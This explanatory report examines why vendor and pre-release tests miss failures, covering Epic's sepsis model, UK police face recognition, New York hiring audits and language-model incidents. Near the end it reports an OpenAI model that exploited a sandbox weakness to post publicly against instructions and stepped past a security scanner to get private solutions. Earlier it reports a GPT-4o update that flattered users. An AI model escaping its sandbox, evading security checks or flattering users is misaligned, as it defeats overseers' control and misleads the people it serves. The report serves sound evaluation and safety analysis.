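Studies of the model's second version found this pattern within single health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.89 overall, but 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from there to hospital, the AUC was only 0.75. In another Boston-area system, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of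 Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found an AUC of 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69.

A vendor can report a higher AUC by testing on everyone who arrives at the hospital instead of only on patients who are admitted. Neither choice is dishonest, but a hospital that wants alerts for its wards should ask for the result on ward patients.

### The second version at four health systems

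Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Customers can retrain it on their own records. In an online meeting in February 2025, two Epic employees told outside researchers that the model's AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

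*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports how version 2 of the sepsis model performed in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Every site had retrained the model on its own past patients before switching it on. To compare the sites, the researchers chose a threshold for each one at which the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis.

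| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for flagging 60% of sepsis patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores above threshold followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

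Epic's own figures for version 2 were a poor guide to how it would perform at a particular hospital, though they were not inflated, since two of the four sites did better than Epic's best result. MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUC, but sepsis was less than a third as common there as in Oregon, so a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis. Hospitals also needed different thresholds. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

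The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour unless a count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model flags 60% of the remaining 70%, it gives a usable warning for 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis. The share left out depends on how quickly a hospital's staff draw blood and its laboratory analyses it, which a vendor cannot learn from tests elsewhere.

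Another problem is that doctors were already seeing the alerts. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to do both could help the patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and all four sites had previously used alerts from version 1. The Boston studies avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from staff.

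Version 2's measured performance also depended on how sepsis was defined. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's hospital quality rules. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A vendor and a hospital could each accurately report a different AUC and appear to disagree about the model.

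### Counting patients or counting predictions

Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's standard model, without local retraining, in the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 stays. When they counted each stay once, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, or about six false alarms for every correct one. When they counted the predictions made during each stay, the AUC fell to 0.62 and about 4% of the alarms were correct, or 24 false alarms for every correct one.

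The same model can have very different positive predictive values on the same patients, depending on whether the hospital counts patients or individual checks. Suppose that staff check two patients' scores every hour, and both patients are above the threshold at 40 checks in a row. One develops sepsis right after the fortieth check and the other never does. If the hospital counts patients, one of the two warnings was correct, so the positive predictive value is 50%. If it asks at each check whether sepsis will begin within eight hours, only the last eight checks on the first patient were correct, so the value is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

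The AUC fell for another reason. The count by stay used each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, but everyone else's highest score from their entire stay. This ignored any false alarms a sepsis patient had set off days earlier. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Much of the AUC of 0.86 may therefore reflect how easy it is to tell very ill patients from those about to go home.

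For the count by prediction, the researchers instead looked at each hour of the stay separately. For every patient still in hospital at that hour, they noted the highest score in the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They averaged the results over all the hours. This is closer to the problem a nurse faces, because she has to choose among the patients who are on the ward at the time.

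The right count for a hospital depends on what its staff do with an alert. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the hospital needs to know how many patients on the list will develop sepsis. If every alert interrupts a nurse, the count by prediction is a better measure of the burden. The gap between the two counts was already present in version 1. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for the condition, reports about 109 alerts per true case in the Michigan study, while the university's own account emphasises the figure of eight patients per case.

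The AUC of 0.62 for version 2 is not definitive either, because Wong and colleagues, who also counted individual predictions, got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Their sites had retrained the model, which may explain part of the difference. They also seem to have pooled predictions from all stages of a stay, so one patient's score on arrival could be compared with another's on the fifth day. The Tufts team compared patients at the same hour. Even in the more favourable study, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

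Hospitals can reduce interruptions by muting further alerts for a patient after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and the mute then silences the alert that would have come at the right time. Wong and colleagues still recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though they recognise that it does not make them more accurate. The vendor's test cannot determine whether muting is worthwhile, because each hospital chooses its own muting rule.

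### What an average says about the next hospital

A hospital that has not tested a model might look at the average result from other places. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies of various sepsis models and found an average AUC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. That interval describes only the uncertainty about the average. The prediction interval, which is the range for a comparable model in a new setting, was 0.660 to 0.983, so a new model could score well below 0.887.

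The calculation shows why the two differ so much. Lee and colleagues first converted each AUC to log-odds, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), so that no result could fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The prediction interval on this scale is approximately

m ± 2 × √(τ² + s²)

where m is the average, s is the uncertainty about the average and τ² measures how much the true results vary between settings. Here m is about 2.35, s about 0.14 and τ² 0.665. More studies would shrink s, but s² is only about 0.02, which is tiny next to 0.665. Even if researchers knew the average perfectly, the interval would still run from about 0.68 to 0.98. A hospital at the lower end would have a model little better than version 1 of Epic's.

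The interval may even be too optimistic. Most studies were retrospective, and many tested a model on data from the same source as its training data. When a study reported several models, Lee and colleagues generally used the best clinically relevant one or the study's main model. Several studies also used the same public collections of intensive-care records, but the range stayed almost as wide when Lee and colleagues kept only one study per collection.

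A hospital considering one product needs to know the spread of results for that product, not for sepsis models in general. Patel and colleagues collected 11 results for version 1 of Epic's model, with an average AUC of 0.65. The same kind of calculation on those results gives a range of roughly 0.50 to 0.78 for the AUC at the next hospital. Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies almost entirely above that. The results for version 2 come from four health systems, too few to estimate the spread well.

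Epic's other models had mixed results in outside tests. Its model for predicting whether a patient will deteriorate had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Its model for predicting death, which hospitals use to plan end-of-life care, fell from 0.89 to 0.76, and its model for missed appointments fell from 0.77 to 0.62. Some of the outside tests covered only special groups, such as cancer patients, so the lower scores do not show that Epic exaggerated. But the gaps varied too much for a buyer to correct a vendor's figures by subtracting a standard amount.

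### Differences in records and images

A model can also fail in a new place because staff there record the same disease differently. Pew describes software that searched patient records for people with lung cancer and particular tumour mutations. It worked well in Washington state but much worse in Kentucky, where the records used different terms for types of cancer. A vendor that compared only the patients' ages and diagnoses in the two states could have missed the problem.

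The data a medical model uses and the diagnoses it is tested against can both be less reliable for some patients. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, note that skin-disease models trained mainly on pictures of light skin do worse on darker skin. The dermatologists who label the pictures also make more mistakes on darker skin. A hospital that tests such a model against its own dermatologists' opinions may therefore get a misleading result for these patients, even though it is using its own data. Confirming the diagnoses by biopsy would be a better check but would cost much more. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, miss dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, so any model that uses their readings has less accurate data about Black patients.

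Buyers often cannot tell whether a vendor tested on patients like theirs. Abdelqader and colleagues cite an analysis which found that most FDA-cleared AI devices had been authorised on the basis of retrospective, single-site studies with limited information about the patients. Even clearance is therefore weak evidence that a device will work in a different hospital. The data behind imaging models has also come from few places. Pew cites a 2020 analysis of 74 studies, most of which used data only from California, New York and Massachusetts, while 34 states contributed no data.

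Published research does not fill the gap. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, examined 275 publications and found that only 20 (7.3%) explicitly analysed fairness or results for separate groups of patients. They favoured reviews and publications on prospective trials, practical use or costs in their selection, so one might have expected more attention to the patients a system would serve.

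### Can hospitals test the models themselves?

Most of these researchers recommend local validation, which means testing a system on the deployer's own data. The history of Epic's model supports this advice. Hospitals using the first version found problems that Epic's figures had not revealed, and Epic's second version addressed several of the criticisms. When Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, version 2 was better at every threshold in all four health systems, although each version's accuracy varied widely from site to site.

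It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local retraining, because all four systems had retrained version 2. The standard version at Tufts reached an AUC of 0.86 per stay, within the range of the retrained ones. This suggests that a hospital can get much of the benefit without retraining, although Tufts's patients may have been easier to rank by risk. Better predictions also do not necessarily lead to better care, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

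Many hospitals do not run such tests. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally, citing 2025 work on US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. Published results do not always lead hospitals to change products either. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

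Testing takes a lot of work. Before its trial, Mass General Brigham had to match each of the model's inputs to an entry in its own records and retrain the model on about 250,000 past visits. Dutta and colleagues then ran it silently for five and a half months, wrote queries to identify sepsis by three definitions and checked a sample of 35 patient records by hand. Pew warns that adapting and monitoring a model takes significant investment and that fine-tuning can take years. There is little evidence on whether this investment pays off. Xu and colleagues found formal economic evaluations in only 4 of the 275 publications they reviewed.

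Small hospitals see too few patients to retrain a model quickly or test it precisely, and money alone would not solve that. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, small hospitals that mostly serve rural areas. Together they had 11,215 visits and 102 cases of sepsis during the five-and-a-half-month study. At that rate, one such hospital would need about 20 years to collect 250,000 visits for retraining. Even a simple test would be imprecise. If the model caught 60% of 51 cases, the average per hospital during the study, its true detection rate would probably be between 47% and 73%.

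These two hospitals could rely on a model trained on patients from their whole network, and it did well there, with an AUC of 0.89. An independent rural hospital has no such network, but it could run the model without showing staff the alerts and have a doctor review the records of 100 flagged patients. If 15 of them had sepsis, the true share among all flagged patients would probably be between 9% and 23%, which may be precise enough to decide whether the alerts are worth the staff's time. The review would not show how many cases the model had missed. To find those, the doctor would also have to read the records of patients who were never flagged. At a hospital where fewer than 1% of visits involve sepsis, that means reading more than 100 records, on average, for each case, flagged or not.

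## What have audits of face recognition and hiring software found?

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Developers had relied mostly on pictures of lighter-skinned people, more of them men than women, and the programs had looked accurate. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the programs on a more balanced set of faces and found that error rates differed by up to 34 percentage points between groups, according to *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021). *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of such audits, notes that the gaps were wider for skin colour and gender combined than for either alone.

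An overall error rate can hide such a gap, just as the chatbot's overall failure rate hid its failures on professional prompts. If a program misclassifies 35% of darker-skinned women and 1% of everyone else, and these women make up 5% of the benchmark, its overall error rate is only 2.7%.

Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the audit for a 2019 paper. The three companies that Gender Shades had named (Microsoft, IBM and Face++) had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, had a 31% error rate for the same group.

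The companies might have improved their products anyway, but a later audit suggests that companies fixed what outsiders had measured and published. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft, whose gender classification had already been publicly audited, had their smallest gaps on that task and large gaps on others. A customer who uses the same company's software for another task can't assume that it has improved there too.

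### Police face searches in the UK

British police use face-recognition software from the company Cognitec to identify people in pictures from security cameras, phones and social media. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought the software for them. The software compares each picture with about 19 million police custody photographs and returns the most similar ones. It gives each possible match a similarity score, and police can set a threshold below which it returns no matches. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

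The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports an independent test of this software. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them in a collection of about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches, the collection included a photograph of the person, and the software ranked it first 3,510 times. Another 3,914 searches were for people with no photograph in the collection, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match.

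| Threshold | Correct matches found | False matches, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
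| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate for Black women was about 100 times that for White women. This ratio is very imprecise because false matches for White women were rare. The rate for Black women is also uncertain because it is based on 60 people, and the true figure is probably between 5% and 15%. But chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between the two rates. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 reduced the ratio to about 5 but widened the gap from 10 percentage points to 57.

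A threshold of 0.9 removed the false matches but introduced a different disparity. The software then found 98% of the Asian people in the collection, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people.

A false match mainly harms the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect. To estimate who these people would be, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match the ethnicity and gender of people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates but only about 1% of arrests. White men made up 29% of the candidates and 69% of arrests. Black women had been 37% of the candidates when the laboratory weighted all groups equally, so their share depends heavily on the mix of people police search for.

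The test differed from police work in ways that reweighting by group does not correct. Most of its pictures were sharp and well posed, unlike many from security cameras. The police also search a database about 100 times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. If every added photograph carried the same independent risk of a false match, a 0.2% false-match rate in the test would become about 19% in the police database. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the police database contains a different mix of people.

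### What the police and government did

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. To judge the trade-off, the police would also need to know how many of the lost matches were correct.

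The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office said that, at the police's setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the collection. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where false-match rates differ greatly between groups. The Home Office nevertheless described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

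The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

The government's main safeguard is to have a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match and look for other evidence. The laboratory did not test how well they do this. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some users had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces (Bot Mutiny, *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS*, 2026). Inspectorate figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) show that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible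 match. With that many matches, officers have to catch a large number of errors.

As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026.

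The Home Office has also bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026), it said that forces could start using the new software in 2027. In the same announcement, it promised a law requiring independent bias tests, and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using a technology.

### How a deployer's threshold can undo a good result

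The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the replacement software identified everyone and made no false matches at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale, which differs from Cognitec's. At a lower threshold of 2010, the false-match rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. At a higher threshold of 7727, the software identified 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

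The Home Office calls this software "without bias", but the test supports that claim only at mid-range thresholds and for pictures like those the laboratory used. Poor pictures tend to lower the score of a correct match, so a force that mostly searches with blurred pictures may lower the threshold to get more leads, which can bring back the differences between groups.

A small change in the threshold can determine whether a test finds a significant difference between groups. The laboratory had earlier tested software from the Japanese company NEC, which also scores similarity from 0 to 1. Computer Weekly reports that the laboratory found no significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that it did find a significant imbalance at 0.58 and 0.56. A vendor can therefore truthfully report no significant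 difference at 0.6 while a customer using 0.56 gets unequal results from the same software.

Audit results also depend on the software version. Responding to the British findings, Cognitec said that the police were using version 5.5 of its software and that upgrades since then had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Even if Cognitec is right, a better result for version 5.9 does not help people whose photographs the police search with version 5.5.

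### New York's audits of hiring software

Employers make a similar choice when they use software to rank job applicants and decide how many to interview. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using such a tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

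The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US federal agencies, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but does not require a ratio of at least 0.8.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, and the ratio is 0.25.

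*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of the tool alone would miss any bias that a recruiter adds when choosing among the applicants the tool recommends.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen audits in the first six months. This does not show how many employers broke the law, because some may not have used a tool that it covers. The city's enforcement also left this unclear. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies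 and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

### Other employers' applicants

Even an employer that obeys the law may publish an audit that reveals little about its own applicants. The city's rules allow an audit to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on other employers' data if it has given the auditor its own data, or if it has never used the tool. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, and the published summary must include the reason and the source of the data. An audit can therefore be based on people who applied for different jobs in another city, or on test data instead of real applicants.

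The rules set no minimum for an employer's share of the pool, even when one employer using the tool has ten times as many applicants as another.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.96 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 550 of 1,100 (50%) | 510 of 1,100 (46%) | 0.93 |

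The pooled data easily passes the four-fifths comparison, but the small employer's own data fails it. The tool may favour a kind of experience that fewer of the small employer's female applicants have. Because the small employer has contributed its data, it is allowed to publish the pooled ratio of 0.93.

Pooling data across employers can also make a tool look biased when it selects men and women at the same rate at every employer. Suppose one employer selects 60% of applicants of each sex and another selects 20%. If 900 men and 100 women apply to the first, and 100 men and 900 women to the second, the pooled rates are 56% for men and 24% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.43.

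### Does one employer have enough applicants?

Vendors can reply, often correctly, that a single client has too few applicants for a reliable audit. If an employer selected 10 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, its impact ratio would be 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.27 to 1.34, so the tool might be strongly biased against women or somewhat biased in their favour. The problem is worse for smaller groups, such as Asian women over 40. The city's rules let an auditor omit impact ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

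The small employer's data in the table give an interval of about 0.42 to 0.86, so the tool almost certainly selects women less often there, though the true ratio may be above 0.8. With 200 men and 200 women and the same selection rates, the upper limit would fall to 0.77. Smaller gaps require far more data. If the rates were 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76, the employer would need about 3,800 applicants of each sex to show that the true ratio was below 0.8. The police software test also had few people in each group, but 60 Black women were enough to reveal a large gap.

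The pooled ratio of 0.93 has a narrower interval, about 0.85 to 1.01, but it mostly describes the large employer's applicants. The vendor can test whether it also applies to the small employer. If the true ratio were the same at both employers, their observed ratios would differ by at least this much only about 1% of the time. An auditor who sees such a result should report the small employer's ratio separately.

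An employer with only 20 male and 20 female applicants cannot measure the ratio reliably, but it can combine several years of applicants if the tool and the jobs have stayed the same. The vendor could also publish how much the ratio varies among its clients. If it ranges from 0.5 to 1.2, a new client should check its own applicants.

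## What have pre-release tests of language models missed?

The hospital and hiring cases mostly involved people who differed from those in the developer's test. Language-model failures have also escaped testing because the model ran with untested settings, because the servers or software that deliver its answers had a fault, or because the problem developed only over a long conversation or task. A more representative sample of users and prompts helps when the users differ, but it would not fix these other three problems.

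### The flattering GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and found that the new version was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had passed every stage of the review described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Results on standard sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality "generally looked good". The safety tests checked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. In the A/B test that followed, which compared two versions of the product on live users, the small number of people who tried the update liked it.

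Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. The company followed the users' approval rather than the testers' impressions. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

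This failure came from measuring the wrong thing more than from poor sampling. The A/B test used real ChatGPT users with their own questions, but it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and people often like a reply that agrees with them. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have given the same favourable result, only more precisely. The training had a similar bias, because the update added thumbs ratings as a reward, and a model that learns to earn thumbs-ups will naturally do well on a test that counts them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

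The harm from flattery can also take time to appear. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may rate an encouraging reply highly and regret the decision a month later, but the rating would still count in the model's favour.

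OpenAI also wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than they had a year earlier, and that its safety work had not focused on this. Better sampling could have revealed this change in use, but OpenAI would still have needed a test that penalised flattery. OpenAI promised to add such a test, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model.

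### Faults in the systems that run the model

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic introduced these faults after releasing the models, so no pre-release test could have caught them.

On August 5, Anthropic's software began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. A separate misconfiguration on August 25 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

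A software update at about the same time exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A language model writes by calculating how probable each possible next word is and then picking one. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable words. The bug sometimes made it drop the most probable one, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

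Anthropic's evaluations were not sensitive enough to show the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first fault would have been particularly hard to detect in its early weeks. If Anthropic had sent a 1,000-question test through the same route as its customers' requests, about eight questions would have gone to the wrong servers. If four of the answers had been wrong as a result, the score would have dropped by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 2 points for a model that gets 90% of the questions right.

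The effect also depended on where a customer bought the model. On Amazon Bedrock, the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults did not affect third-party clouds. A customer who tested Claude on Bedrock in late August would have learned little about the quality of answers on Anthropic's own service.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* reports that Anthropic's privacy controls kept its engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify and reproduce the faults. The controls limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. Anthropic stores its consumer chats, so for those chats the data existed but the engineers lacked permission to read it.

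This is an unusually clear example of hidden data delaying a repair, though Anthropic does not say how many days the limits added. The first fixes came about four weeks after the first fault. The diagnosis was also slow because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms, and because Anthropic had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, its staff did not immediately suspect that day's traffic change. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs. Such feedback can get around the privacy limits because engineers can see the answers users submit, but it only covers mistakes that users notice.

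Engineers can look for many such faults without any user data. They can run the same prompts on each type of server, or compare a fast calculation with a slower, exact one. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, added a check for unexpected characters and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. He was surprised that Anthropic planned to rely mainly on more evaluations. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, although that bug depended on unrelated conditions and would have been hard to catch with any single check.

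### Settings that differed from the test

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, again reported worse answers. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the product around the model.

One change caused trouble only in sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back, to make the session cheaper to resume. A bug made the software delete it at every later turn as well, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

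In another change, Anthropic told the model to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

The third change lowered the default amount of reasoning. Anthropic had correctly predicted from its tests that answers would be slightly worse and waits much shorter, but it misjudged its users, who preferred better answers to shorter waits.

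Even a representative sample of programming questions would not have revealed the idle-session fault if the tester had asked them one after another. To find it, someone had to use the public version, leave it for an hour and return. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use that exact version.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI had a more serious surprise with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited and monitored internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed.

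On one occasion, the model was working on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the challenge's instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block such posts, then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on posting publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already used the model's method in their own entries.

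A longer task gives a model more chances to do something wrong. If the chance of an unwanted action were one in 10,000 at each step, the model would take at least one such action in 0.2% of 20-step tasks but in 39% of 5,000-step tasks. This calculation assumes that the chance stays constant, which is probably too optimistic. A model that keeps trying after it meets a barrier gets into situations it would never reach if it stopped. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. A developer therefore cannot predict the failure rate on long tasks just by scaling up the rate measured on short ones.

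In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it got past the scanner through a series of steps. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome. A test that judges one action at a time could therefore pass every step.

A long run could be seen as another kind of case that the test should have included, and OpenAI recommends that tests match real use in length as well as content. But a developer cannot collect such runs from past use, because they depend on what the new model does. Logs of earlier models would mostly have contained runs that stopped at the barrier. Even a perfect sample of staff requests would have missed these failures if each test had ended after a few minutes.

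OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the replay covered situations OpenAI already knew about and the company assessed its own results.

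OpenAI could respond this way because the users were its own staff and it could inspect what the model had done. If OpenAI had first released the model to a bank with zero data retention, it would have depended largely on the bank to notice and report the problem.

### Medical advice for members of the public

Medical chatbots provide the best evidence on what happens when the users differ from those in the test. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, compared how well language models assessed medical cases alone with how well people did with their help. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models are old: OpenAI's GPT-4o, the open-weight Llama 3, and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers.

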